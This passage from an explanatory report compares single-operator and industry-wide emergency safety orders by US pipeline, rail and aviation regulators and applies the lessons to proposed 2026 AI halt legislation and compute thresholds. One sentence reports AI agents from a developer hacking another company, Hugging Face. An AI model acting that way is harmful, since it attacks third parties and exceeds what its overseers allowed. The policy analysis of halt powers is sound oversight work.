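# Industry-wide and single-operator emergency safety orders in US transport regulation, and what they imply for an AI halt

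## What is an emergency safety order, and whom can it bind?

An emergency safety order is a binding command from a government agency that takes effect before the people it binds have had a hearing. Agencies issue such orders when waiting for a hearing could lead to deaths. In the United States, three regulators in the Department of Transportation can issue them, covering pipelines, railroads and aircraft. Some orders bind a single company, while others bind every company that uses a certain product, or a whole industry. In 2026, members of Congress proposed a comparable power to impose an AI halt, a government order to suspend the training, internal use or deployment of AI models. Anyone who drafts or uses such a power has to decide whom the order should bind, a decision transport regulators have faced for decades.

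The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) oversees pipelines that carry gas and hazardous liquids, and runs a separate program for hazardous materials that travel by rail, air or other means. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) oversees railroad safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and the companies that operate them. Congress gave the pipeline and railroad powers to the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated the pipeline power to the head of PHMSA (PHMSA, *Pipeline Safety*, 2019) and the railroad power to the head of FRA (FRA, *FRA Emergency Order No. 24*, 2005).

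### The two ordinary procedures

Federal agencies ordinarily bind companies through rules or adjudications, and Congress set the procedure for both in the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA). A rule normally applies to everyone in a given position and governs future conduct, such as a requirement that every railroad inspect its brakes at a set interval. In an adjudication, the agency decides a particular case and issues an order to the parties. For example, it might find that one railroad neglected its brakes and order it to repair specific cars.

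A rule that binds the public normally goes through notice and comment. The agency publishes the proposed rule and its legal authority for it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Interested people can then send in written comments, which the agency must consider. The agency must publish the final rule, with a short statement of its basis and purpose, at least thirty days before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), cites the Supreme Court's view that this process matters because it gives the people affected fair warning and a chance to be heard, and gives the agency a chance to catch its own mistakes.

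A company in an adjudication gets more individual treatment. Where a statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing, the agency must tell the company the time and place of the hearing, the legal authority for it, and the points of fact and law at issue. The company can submit facts, arguments and settlement offers, and if the two sides cannot agree, it gets a hearing and a decision. Under the U.S. Code, the official who hears the evidence generally may not work under the agency's investigators or prosecutors. The vast majority of federal adjudications depart from this formal model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (2021).

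An agency usually owes a hearing when it acts on one company and public comment when it acts on many, but the number of companies doesn't determine which procedure applies. The APA's definition of a rule covers statements of "general or particular applicability", so an agency can aim a rule at one company, and the notice provision in the U.S. Code allows for rules whose subjects the agency has named and personally served. The APA defines an order as an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rulemaking, with no limit on how many parties it may bind. An emergency order to a whole industry is therefore hard to classify, because it applies as broadly as a typical rule but takes the form of an order.

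Congress also lets agencies skip notice and comment under the good cause exception. The agency must find, and explain in the rule, that these steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Congressional Research Service reports figures from Congress's audit office showing that, from 2003 to 2010, agencies published about 35% of major rules (broadly, those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more) without a proposal. They claimed good cause for about 77% of those, or a little over one in four of all major rules. But courts read the exception narrowly. They can accept a threat to public safety as good cause only if the agency has documented it.

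### Order first, hearing afterwards

An emergency order reverses the usual sequence by taking effect before the party it binds can object. Congress gave the government this power over railroads in 1970. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's section *Emergency authority*, the Secretary of Transportation must first decide, based on testing, inspection, investigation or research, that an unsafe condition or practice has caused an emergency involving a hazard of death, injury or significant harm to the environment. The Secretary may then immediately impose the restrictions and prohibitions needed to end or reduce the emergency. The order must describe the dangerous condition and set out how a railroad can obtain relief. The railroad gets an opportunity for review after the order is issued, under the APA section that governs formal adjudication.

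If a railroad petitions for review and the review is unfinished thirty days after the date of the order, the order lapses unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency continues. This limit is modest, because the Secretary who imposed the order can also extend it, and Congress set no maximum duration while the emergency lasts.

An agency could instead ask a judge to stop the danger. Until Congress changed the law in 2005, the Department of Transportation had to do this for hazardous materials in transit, by asking the Justice Department to file a civil suit and seek a restraining order or an injunction. According to PHMSA, the government could rarely get one before the shipment arrived. Congress later addressed the same problem of delay in pipeline law, which allows emergency orders when there is an imminent hazard, meaning a danger likely enough to cause serious harm before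 a formal proceeding could finish.

### One company, one product or one industry

A single-operator order is an emergency order addressed to one named company or facility. In February 2024, for example, the Federal Railroad Administration ordered the Blackwell Northern Gateway Railroad, a short line in Oklahoma, to stop running trains until it met the order's requirements. The order followed multiple derailments and safety violations, according to Railfan & Railroad Magazine (2024).

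A product-wide order binds everyone who operates a given product, such as one aircraft type. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) barred U.S. certificated operators from flying the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9, two versions of the 737 MAX.

An industry-wide order binds all companies in an industry, or all that share a stated characteristic. In August 2013, weeks after a train derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, the Federal Railroad Administration (2013) prohibited all railroads from leaving trains carrying specified hazardous materials unattended outside yards and terminals without authorization.

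The evidence a regulator needs depends on the scope of the order. To close Blackwell, FRA needed evidence about Blackwell. The 737 MAX order concerned aircraft that several airlines flew, so FAA could act without finding fault with any one airline. In 2013 FRA had even less evidence about the companies its order covered. The accident had happened in Canada, investigators had not finished their work, and FRA was acting against a practice that might lead to the same result on American track. An order to a group must also define who belongs to it. PHMSA's pipeline emergency orders, for instance, are meant for operators that share a characteristic or condition, such as pipe with the same manufacturing flaw.

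FRA can decide how many operators an order binds separately from how severely it restricts them. After a Metro-North commuter train crashed in 2013, FRA issued an order that bound only that railroad and let it keep running. Metro-North had to modify its signal system so that trains obeyed speed limits and, until it had done so, use two qualified employees to operate trains where major speed restrictions applied (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013). FRA can also issue safety advisories, which contain only guidance and recommendations and bind no one. Alongside its 2013 order on unattended trains, it issued an advisory recommending that railroads review their crew staffing.

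The scope of a command also does not determine its legal form. In November 2025, after an engine and its pylon detached from an MD-11 during takeoff, the Federal Aviation Administration prohibited all MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them and made any necessary corrections. It used an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires operators to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. The agency sent the directive directly to the known U.S. owners and operators, and invited public comment only when it later published the text as a final rule.

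### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

An order to every AI developer would cover university laboratories and small firms as well as the few companies that build the most capable systems, so lawmakers look for a way to distinguish those companies. They often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Computers use these operations to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of pieces of text in the training data, then by six. By that estimate, training a model with one trillion weights on about 17 trillion pieces of text takes about 10^26 operations.

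10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need just under four months.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties or powers apply. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. The model must also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modification, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. California law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, uses the same figure for frontier models. Another House bill, the AI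 Kill Switch Act, sets its threshold in dollars. It would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

Compute is an attractive criterion because a developer can estimate it before training and calculate it afterwards from the chips used and the hours they ran, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. But compute measures the resources used in training and is only a weak direct measure of how dangerous the resulting model is. A model trained with more compute than the threshold may be harmless, and a better training method may produce a dangerous model with less.

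The FRONTIER Act would partly address this difficulty. It would direct a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set the threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. But the official could only raise the threshold. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, the threshold would need to come down, which would take another act of Congress.

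### Whom should an AI halt name?

The question became a live one on July 23, 2026, when House members introduced both the FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the AI Kill Switch Act, each of which would let a cabinet secretary order an emergency halt. Pressure for such bills had grown after AI agents from the developer OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

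If one developer loses control of a model, the government could order that developer to stop, based on evidence about that model, much as FRA closed Blackwell. If the developer had already released the model and many other companies were running it, the closer parallel would be an aircraft type, and the order would have to bind everyone who operates it. Or the government could order every developer above a compute threshold to stop, on the theory that they all train similar systems in similar ways and the failure was merely discovered at one of them first. A narrow order is easier to support with evidence, but it lets competitors continue with what may be the same danger. A broad order removes that risk but also halts developers whose models the government may know very little about.

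Under the FRONTIER Act, the threshold only determines which developers may receive an order. Each order would still have to identify the developer and the model, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to determine, at least provisionally, that the development or use of that model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power to halt every developer above the threshold at once would be much broader. To use it, the government would need evidence that the danger comes from the scale of training itself or from a practice those developers share.

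## How does the pipeline regulator's industry-wide order differ from its single-operator order?

PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, can issue two kinds of emergency order. A corrective action order goes to the operator of a hazardous facility, in practice always a single company. An industry-wide order, which PHMSA's regulations call an "emergency order", goes to every operator that shares a dangerous condition. PHMSA has had the power to issue industry-wide orders only since 2016, and they require it to weigh wider effects, explain more of its reasoning and offer the companies a more formal hearing than for a corrective action order.

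### Corrective action orders

Under the U.S. Code, PHMSA can order an operator to take corrective action if it decides that a pipeline facility is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment. The danger can come from how the facility operates, or from the equipment, material or technique that went into it. PHMSA must consider, where relevant:

- the pipe's age, physical properties and method of manufacture
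- the substance it carries, and at what pressure
- the local climate, geology and soil
- how many people live nearby
- whether a hazardous liquid line runs close to environmentally sensitive areas
- any recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

It can add any other factor it considers appropriate. Most of the list concerns a particular pipe in a particular place.

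Under eCFR's *Pipeline Safety Enforcement and Regulatory Procedures*, the government's online text of the regulations, PHMSA can decide that a certain material or technique is hazardous. It can then treat a facility that contains the material as hazardous unless the operator shows that there is no danger in its particular circumstances. This is the closest a single-operator order comes to a judgment about a whole class of pipe, but PHMSA still has to address each order to a particular operator.

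PHMSA ordinarily proposes a corrective action order before it issues one. The operator has ten days to respond or request a hearing, which PHMSA should hold within 15 days of the request. The lawyer who presides comes from PHMSA's own legal office but is barred from investigative or prosecutorial work. The hearing is informal, and strict rules of evidence don't apply. The lawyer then makes a recommendation to the Associate Administrator for Pipeline Safety, who decides.

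PHMSA can skip the notice if it decides that waiting would likely cause serious harm. The order then takes effect at once, and the operator can contest it afterwards on much the same timetable. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Enforcement Procedures* (2025), a manual for agency staff, reserves this route for cases that need immediate corrective measures. If a hazardous facility can safely wait for a hearing, staff should propose the order first. For risks that an operator can correct over time, staff can propose a safety order, which is slower, also goes to one operator, and always follows notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

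A corrective action order lasts until the Associate Administrator decides that the facility is no longer hazardous, unless the order specifies a duration. It does not lapse if PHMSA misses its target date for the hearing. An operator that disobeys faces an administrative penalty of up to $272,926 a day, capped at $2,729,245 for a related series of violations, or about ten days at the maximum rate. A large company might rather pay that than close a profitable pipeline, but PHMSA can also ask the Attorney General to seek enforcement in federal court. The same penalties apply to industry-wide orders.

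In September 2026 PHMSA issued a corrective action order that covered one company's entire network of hazardous liquid pipelines. *Sunoco pipeline leak similar to Upper Makefield spill prompts federal directive* (2026), by the public broadcaster WHYY, traces the order to two leaks. The first, in Pennsylvania, contaminated drinking water with jet fuel. PHMSA's preliminary investigation found that it went undetected for 16 months. The leak began at a failed repair sleeve, a casing fitted around damaged pipe. In May 2025 PHMSA ordered Sunoco, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, to check every sleeve of that type along the 105-mile pipeline. The second leak then released 600 gallons of crude oil in Michigan from a slightly different type of sleeve on another Energy Transfer pipeline.

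PHMSA responded with an order covering all the hazardous liquid pipelines that Energy Transfer and its subsidiaries own and operate. The company had to restrict pressure and inventory its repair sleeves, among other measures. PHMSA inferred a "system-wide risk" from the similarity of the leaks and the company's apparent inability to detect them. The company also could not find repair records for the two failed sleeves or for hundreds of others. This extensive evidence about one company supported an order far wider than the two leak sites. Other operators received only a safety advisory, which PHMSA had sent to all hazardous liquid operators in June 2026, before the order.

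### The gap that Congress filled in 2016

Before 2016, PHMSA had no quick way to bind several companies at once. In its interim rule that year, PHMSA said its statute did not allow it to issue a corrective action order to more than one owner or operator. Safety orders had the same limit. If a mill had sold brittle pipe to thirty companies, PHMSA would have had to issue thirty orders, each with its own finding about a facility.

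The regulator could have sent all thirty companies an advisory bulletin, but they would not have had to obey it. The law firm Bracewell, in *PHMSA Implements New Emergency Safety Authority Effective Immediately*, wrote that such bulletins "lack a meaningful enforcement trigger". A rule made through notice and comment would have bound all the companies, but it would have come too late to help in an emergency.

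Congress closed the gap with section 16 of the Protecting our Infrastructure of Pipelines and Enhancing Safety Act of 2016 (PIPES Act). It lets PHMSA impose restrictions, prohibitions and safety measures on pipeline owners and operators without prior notice or a hearing. Congress set deadlines of 60 days for temporary regulations and 270 days for final ones. PHMSA published the temporary regulations in October 2016. It published the final ones in October 2019, about two and a half years late.

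In the final rule, PHMSA gave three examples of when it might issue an industry-wide order:

1. A natural disaster affects many pipelines in one region.
2. Someone discovers a serious flaw in pipe, equipment or a supplier's materials.
3. An accident reveals that an industry practice is unsafe and needs immediate or temporary correction.

PHMSA would have to define the affected group differently for each kind of hazard. After a flood, it could mark the affected area on a map, and for flawed pipe it could name the manufacturer and the years of production. The group is harder to define for an unsafe practice, because companies may follow the practice in different ways. The evidence also differs by hazard. Tests on samples of flawed pipe are direct evidence about other pipe from the same batch. An accident at one company shows only that a practice failed there, so PHMSA would have to explain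 why it expects the practice to fail elsewhere.

Congress borrowed much of the procedure from PHMSA's existing power over hazardous materials in transit, for which the agency had adopted procedures in 2011. The U.S. Code defines an imminent hazard for those materials in nearly the same words as for pipelines. Section 16 also required the Department of Transportation to use the same procedures for formal hearings and the judge's report, and to follow the rest of the review process as closely as practicable. When pipeline companies later asked for more time between the judge's report and the final decision, PHMSA answered that it had no discretion to move the judge's deadline.

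### What PHMSA must decide before it issues an industry-wide order

PHMSA can issue an industry-wide order only to address an imminent hazard. The regulations define this as a condition relating to a pipeline facility that presents "a substantial likelihood" that death, serious illness, severe injury or substantial endangerment may occur before a formal proceeding to reduce the risk could reasonably be expected to finish. A hazard that is unlikely to hurt anyone for two years is therefore not imminent if a proceeding would take six months.

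The interim rule referred to a formal "administrative" proceeding. The American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, pointed out that Congress had not used that word, and PHMSA removed it. The agency must now consider how long a formal proceeding would take, "whatever its form". Neither Congress nor PHMSA put a number on "substantial likelihood", and the word "may" loosens the test further, so PHMSA does not have to show that harm will probably occur.

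PHMSA also does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. Three industry groups argued that a violation of pipeline law could not by itself justify an emergency order, and that PHMSA should not find a company in violation before giving it a hearing. PHMSA replied that it could include possible violations among its preliminary facts, but would not use an emergency order to allege or find one. It has other procedures for that. An industry-wide order addresses a danger, so it can bind a company that has followed every regulation.

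Even when it finds an imminent hazard, PHMSA can impose restrictions "only to the extent necessary" to abate it. If lower pressure would make a certain kind of pipe safe, PHMSA would struggle to justify closing every line that contains it. Industry groups asked for these words in the definition of an emergency order. PHMSA put them in the provision that grants the power instead, and said they made clear that the agency could not use an emergency order in place of notice-and-comment rulemaking. (Whether a court might still treat such an order as a rule is a separate question, for a later section.)

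Under the U.S. Code, the order must also explain why PHMSA's single-operator powers (corrective action orders and safety orders) are insufficient. If only two companies had installed a defective valve, for instance, PHMSA would have to say why two corrective action orders would not be enough. The order must also describe the hazard, explain how PHMSA tailored the order to it, identify the entities bound, list the restrictions and set out how an operator can obtain relief.

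Congress gave PHMSA different things to weigh as well. Before it issues an industry-wide order, the agency must consider, "as appropriate", the effects on:

- public health and safety
- the national or regional economy, and national security
- operators' ability to maintain reliable and continuous service.

The order must explain how PHMSA took these effects into account. The listed factors for a corrective action order include neither the economy nor continuity of service, although PHMSA could consider them under the catch-all. The extra duty makes sense because customers may be able to get fuel by another route when one pipeline closes, but an order that closes every pipeline in a region could close the alternatives too. Losing heating in winter is also a safety risk, so PHMSA may have to weigh that risk against the danger from the pipelines.

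PHMSA must also consult federal and state agencies and other knowledgeable bodies, again "as the Secretary determines appropriate". The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, whose members run long-distance gas pipelines, argued that under this wording PHMSA could choose whom to consult, but not whether to consult. It wanted PHMSA to consult at least the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission whenever an order covered pipelines that the commission regulates. PHMSA refused to list bodies that it would always consult, and said it also had discretion over when consultation was appropriate. That reading helps PHMSA act quickly, but it also means that, in the most urgent cases, PHMSA might issue a very broad order after speaking to few people outside the agency.

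PHMSA must then notify the operators. Its interim rule exempted emergency orders from the usual requirement of personal service and relied on publication in the Federal Register and on the agency's website, to which industry groups objected. The final rule requires PHMSA to publish the order and to serve it on every operator it reasonably expects the order to affect, by certified mail, courier or an electronic method with reliable proof of receipt. PHMSA said it could serve orders quickly because every pipeline operator files annual reports, which keep its database current. A government that wanted to halt every AI developer above a compute threshold would need a similar list before the emergency began.

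### A thirty-day clock with several petitioners

An operator that objects to the order can petition PHMSA to change or end it. The regulations set no deadline for filing, but PHMSA has thirty days to decide once an operator files. Unlike the railroad time limit, the thirty-day limit starts only when someone petitions.

Suppose PHMSA orders forty companies to reduce pressure in pipe from one manufacturer, and Company A petitions and asks for a formal hearing. Within three days, the Associate Administrator must send the petition to the Department of Transportation's Office of Hearings, which assigns an administrative law judge, an executive-branch official who conducts formal hearings. PHMSA's lawyers must respond within five days of the petition. The judge can issue subpoenas, take depositions and hear witnesses. PHMSA must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that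 the order is valid.

Company B petitions on day 8 but doesn't want a hearing. If Company A's hearing has not begun and the petitions share issues of fact or law, the Associate Administrator can combine them. Company B then doesn't have to take part in the hearing, but the judge will consider its petition with Company A's. The fuel manufacturers' trade association wanted PHMSA to combine petitions only with the companies' consent, because each company has its own right to a review. PHMSA refused, since dozens of petitions could raise much the same point.

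The judge must issue a report and recommendation by day 25. A company has five days to ask the Associate Administrator to reconsider the report if it comes out by day 20, and two days if it comes out later. To fit this step into the schedule, PHMSA gave up its own right to reply. The Associate Administrator must decide by day 30. If there is no decision by then, the order lapses unless the head of PHMSA finds in writing that the imminent hazard still exists.

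Company B filed eight days later, but its petition does not extend the thirty-day period. PHMSA said that when it combines petitions, the period starts for all of them on the date of the first. The gas pipeline association had asked PHMSA to put this rule in the text of the regulation, but PHMSA thought that unnecessary and included it only in its explanation of the text. A lapse would also help companies that never petitioned, because the order itself would cease to be effective.

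A late petition is harder to deal with because PHMSA can't combine it with the others once the hearing has begun. Suppose Company C files on day 20, after the hearing has begun, and PHMSA upholds the order on day 30 but has not decided Company C's petition by day 50. One paragraph of the regulation keeps an upheld order in force until the hazard ends, but under the next, an order lapses when PHMSA leaves a petition undecided for thirty days. The regulation doesn't state which paragraph would prevail.

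Congress and PHMSA may also have counted the thirty days differently. The statute starts the period "on the date on which the petition is filed", so the filing date seems to be the first day. PHMSA's regulation leaves out the filing date and, if the last day falls on a weekend or holiday, extends the period to the next working day. For a petition filed on March 1, the statutory period would end on March 30 and PHMSA's on March 31 at the earliest. If PHMSA waited until its own last day to find that the hazard continued, a company could argue that the order had already lapsed.

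The written finding lets PHMSA keep the order in effect while it finishes the review. The petition stays open, and the Associate Administrator can still modify or terminate the order. The company can then either go to court at once or wait for the decision and challenge that, but not both. The court must expedite the case, but filing suit does not suspend the order.

### Release, reassessment and orders that nobody contests

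One operator may remove a danger long before the others do. Two industry groups asked PHMSA to confirm that it could then lift an order for that operator alone. PHMSA confirmed this and said that each emergency order would explain how an individual company could petition for release. It also said that it could relax part of an order when circumstances changed.

In the example of the forty companies, Company A might replace the suspect pipe within three weeks. PHMSA could then release Company A while the other thirty-nine continued at reduced pressure. If PHMSA refused, Company A could challenge the refusal in court. PHMSA can therefore start with a broad order when it knows little about each company and narrow it as it learns more. But a company whose pipe was never dangerous has to comply until PHMSA releases it.

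If no company petitions, the thirty-day period never starts. Congress set no final date for this case, so the order stays in force until PHMSA decides in writing that the imminent hazard is over or a court terminates the order. This is true whether a company stays silent because it agrees with the order or because it can't afford to fight it.

PHMSA added a review requirement that no commenter had asked for. After an order has been in effect for more than 365 days, the head of the agency must assess whether the hazard continues. If it has ended, PHMSA must rescind the order and notify the operators. If it continues, PHMSA must begin a rulemaking "as soon as practicable" and propose the order's requirements as ordinary regulations, on which the public can comment.

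Under the provision, a danger that lasts more than a year no longer calls for an emergency procedure. But PHMSA only has to begin the rulemaking, with no deadline for finishing it, and the order remains in force in the meantime. PHMSA could also remove the provision through a later rulemaking, because it comes from the agency's regulations and not from the statute. It hadn't done so by August 2026. The agency changed several other parts of its enforcement procedures in April of that year, but the eCFR sections on emergency orders still dated from 2019.

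### Why only the wider order comes with a formal hearing

The two orders differ in most of their procedures:

| | Corrective action order | Industry-wide order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The operator of a hazardous facility, in practice one company | All operators that share a dangerous condition or practice |
| Who issues it | Associate Administrator for Pipeline Safety | Administrator, the head of PHMSA |
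| Finding required | The facility is or would be hazardous; to skip notice, delay would be likely to result in serious harm | An imminent hazard exists |
| Main factors | The pipe, its contents and its surroundings | Public safety, the economy, national security and continuity of service |
| Hearing on request | Informal, before a PHMSA lawyer | Formal, before an administrative law judge |
| If PHMSA takes too long over a challenge | The order stays in force | The order lapses after 30 days unless PHMSA finds that the hazard continues |
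| Later reassessment | No fixed date | After 365 days |
| Where a company can sue | Court of appeals | District court |

Chaparral Energy, an oil and gas company, asked PHMSA to offer formal hearings for corrective action orders as well as emergency orders, since PHMSA can issue both without warning. PHMSA declined, partly because the request went beyond the scope of its rulemaking. It added that Congress had authorized companies to request a formal hearing in a PHMSA enforcement action only in section 16, "presumably because emergency orders potentially can have much broader impacts" than orders to a single operator.

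PHMSA was guessing at Congress's reason, as the word "presumably" shows, and cited no evidence for it. Its claim also depends on what counts as an enforcement action. A neighboring section of the U.S. Code gives operators a hearing on the record, which normally means a formal one, when PHMSA questions whether they have enough insurance or other financial backing.

The explanation is still plausible because a mistake in an industry-wide order could interrupt fuel supplies across a region, and the public has an interest in a careful hearing whether or not any one company does. But a company can lose just as much under a corrective action order, and it may also lose customers if its competitors keep running. Chaparral had a good point if the hearing is meant to protect the company. Congress seems to have matched the formality of the hearing to the total harm a mistaken order could cause.

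Chaparral also asked PHMSA to have the courts of appeals hear challenges to emergency orders, as they generally do for its other orders. PHMSA could not do so, because Congress had specifically named the district courts. The choice of court could matter more when an order binds many companies, because operators could sue in several districts and judges could reach different conclusions about the same order.

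### Has PHMSA ever issued an industry-wide pipeline order?

PHMSA's records suggest that it has never issued an emergency order. Its *Summary of Enforcement Actions*, which classifies the orders it issued from 2002 to 2024, has categories for corrective action orders, safety orders, consent orders and several others, but none for emergency orders. A companion table of the cases PHMSA has opened has no such category either. The November 2025 staff manual also omits emergency orders from its list of enforcement tools, nine years after Congress created the power.

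This evidence is not proof. The tables cover enforcement against individual operators, so PHMSA might record an industry-wide order elsewhere. They also end in December 2024. The omission from the manual is even weaker evidence, because the manual guides staff in choosing enforcement cases, while only the head of the agency can issue an emergency order. Still, PHMSA must publish every emergency order in the Federal Register and on its website, so one would be hard to miss.

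In recent cases where several companies shared a risk, PHMSA has instead taken steps such as issuing an advisory bulletin. One bulletin followed a March 2023 explosion at a candy factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, that killed seven people and injured ten. National Law Review's *PHMSA Issues Advisory Bulletin to Owners and Operators* (2026) reports that investigators concluded that heat from a corroded underground steam pipe had degraded a plastic gas fitting made in 1982. Gas leaked from the fitting, spread underground and ignited. The NTSB recommended that PHMSA advise all the gas distribution operators it regulates to address the risk from such fittings, including by replacing them.

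In January 2026 PHMSA published a non-binding advisory bulletin, as the NTSB had asked, although the case looked like PHMSA's second example, a serious flaw in equipment that many companies use. To issue an industry-wide order, PHMSA would have had to show, almost three years after the accident, that the fittings presented an imminent hazard across the industry. But the fitting had failed after exposure to unusual heat, so the danger at any given site depended partly on what lay underground nearby.

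PHMSA handled the repair sleeves similarly, advising all hazardous liquid operators but issuing an order only to Energy Transfer. It had evidence of two similar leaks and hundreds of missing records at Energy Transfer, and would have needed comparable evidence about a practice or product to bind the rest of the industry. These cases suggest that PHMSA does not readily turn a shared risk into a binding order for the whole industry, even though Congress has given it that power. They do not show that it considered such an order and rejected it. If PHMSA has never issued an industry-wide order, no court has reviewed one and no petition has tested the thirty-day timetable.

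## When has the railroad regulator ordered one railroad, and when all of them?

FRA, the railroad regulator, issues both narrow and broad orders under the same section of the U.S. Code, whereas PHMSA has a separate power for each. FRA has used that section to close one neglected line in California and to change how railroads across the country park trains of crude oil. It has usually ordered a single railroad to act when inspectors found the danger there, and the whole industry when the danger came from a practice that many railroads shared. These situations can be hard to tell apart, as FRA's response to two passenger trains that took curves too fast shows.

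### One power for both scopes

The U.S. Code doesn't specify how many railroads must share the unsafe condition or practice behind an emergency order. FRA's website once said that it issues these orders over an unsafe condition or practice "by a railroad", but the statute does not contain those words. A collapsing bridge can count as an unsafe condition, and a careless way of setting switches can count as an unsafe practice whether one railroad follows it or hundreds do.

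Congress also did not attach extra duties to a broad order. Unlike PHMSA, FRA does not have to weigh the economic effects or explain why single-operator orders would not be enough. Whether an order covers one railroad or all of them, the main limit is that its restrictions and prohibitions must be necessary to abate the emergency.

FRA must ordinarily hold a hearing, where people can speak in person, before it issues a railroad safety regulation or order. For an emergency order, it can skip that hearing, and railroads get a review afterwards instead.

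The deadline for that review could let one railroad's late petition end an order that binds many. Suppose FRA issues an order to the whole industry on June 1. The thirty-day period ends on June 30, no matter when a petition arrives, so a railroad that petitions on June 28 leaves FRA almost no time to finish the review. If FRA neither finishes in time nor extends the order, the order presumably lapses for every other railroad too. Congress did not specify what happens if the petition arrives after June 30.

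The statute also lets a railroad employee sue in federal district court to compel an order if FRA has failed "without any reasonable basis" to issue one and the employee may face imminent physical injury as a result.

FRA has changed this procedure little recently. In 2025, a final rule made administrative updates, such as new addresses. The *Code of Federal Regulations' Issuance and review of emergency order*, current to February 2026, still lets the head of FRA take specific sections of track out of service on the recommendation of the agency's track staff, with a review afterwards.

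### Three railroads that FRA stopped trusting

In November 1998 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) closed the Northwestern Pacific Railroad, a 286-mile line in northern California, with Emergency Order No. 21. FRA's *Emergency Order to Prevent Operation of Trains on Northwestern Pacific Railroad’s trackage* describes the gentler steps the agency had tried first. In June 1997 the railroad signed an agreement to carry out eleven repair and training measures, but a year later it had completed three. FRA then issued a compliance order, which the railroad largely ignored.

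Federal and state inspectors returned that autumn and found 298 defects on the southern part of the line, most of them in the crossties that hold the rails in place. Warning signals were out of service at 32 of the railroad's 127 signaled road crossings. One crossing in Petaluma carried 22,000 vehicles a day. Train crews were supposed to stop and flag down traffic wherever a signal had failed, but inspectors found a crew that had not.

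FRA prohibited all trains on the line except slow work trains making repairs. The order named one railroad but also affected another, the California Western, which used about a mile of the track to reach its passenger terminal. To reopen the whole line, Northwestern Pacific had to repair its track and signals, train its staff and produce a maintenance plan. It could also reopen one section at a time, once it had met the system-wide requirements. Regular freight service did not return to the southern end until 2011.

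The Blackwell Northern Gateway Railroad had a much shorter history of trouble when FRA closed it in 2024, about four months after new owners took over. According to the Federal Register's *Emergency Order To Prevent Operation of Trains and Other On-Track Rail Equipment* (2024), FRA found no track inspection records from the new owners' first three months. It also found evidence that a co-owner had driven trains without the required qualifications, causing derailments, and had told employees to falsify records of their working hours. After an inspection, the railroad's manager responded by saying that it would take all its track out of service. Eleven days after that inspection, witnesses saw one of the railroad's maintenance vehicles nearly hit a car at a crossing where the signals were not working.

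FRA set fourteen conditions for full relief from the order, including a joint inspection of all the track and proof that the railroad had qualified its engineers. If the railroad ran trains despite the order, FRA could fine it up to $142,063 a day for aggravated violations. FRA could also fine individuals who willfully broke the order, or bar them from safety-sensitive work.

FRA used a milder order against SEPTA, the Philadelphia area's public transport authority, on October 1, 2025. SEPTA's Silverliner IV cars, which date from the 1970s, had caught fire or overheated five times that year. In August, SEPTA sent FRA a plan to deal with the problem, but two of the five incidents happened after that, within three days in September. One involved a car that had already overheated in June. According to FRA's early information, someone had since fitted the wrong replacement part. In the other,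 crews and maintenance staff had seen a warning light and not acted on it before a motor caught fire.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Ensuring the Safe Operation* (2025) let SEPTA keep running the cars but required it to take each one out of service for an inspection within thirty days. SEPTA also had to install circuits that would cut the power if equipment overheated. It could obtain full relief from the order by completing all the required work or by removing the cars from service altogether.

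FRA later granted partial relief, moving two deadlines to November 14 and December 5 and adding three conditions. SEPTA finished the inspections on November 14 and had repaired 180 of 223 cars by January, according to CBS News' *SEPTA to resume all Regional Rail morning express service Monday* (2026). SEPTA resumed its normal timetable on January 12, as it reported in *Responding to the Federal Railroad Administration Emergency Order*. This did not end the order, because FRA still had to approve full relief.

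In all three cases FRA wrote that it could no longer rely on the railroad's cooperation or assurances. It had evidence that the equipment or track was dangerous and that the company would not fix it unless forced to. Evidence of such unwillingness is hard to gather for an entire industry, and it would be unfair to assume that every railroad behaves like Blackwell.

### Metro-North, Amtrak and the same kind of crash

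On December 1, 2013, a Metro-North commuter train entered a 30 mph curve in the Bronx at about 82 mph and derailed, killing four people and injuring more than 60. Metro-North had a control system that could slow a train if the engineer ignored a signal, but had not programmed it to enforce the lower speed limit at that curve.

FRA issued Emergency Order No. 29 five days later, while investigators were still at work. It required Metro-North to list, by December 10, every place on its main tracks where the speed limit fell by more than 20 mph, and to submit a plan by December 31 for making the signals enforce the limits. FRA also required a second crew member in the cab at those places until the railroad had finished the changes.

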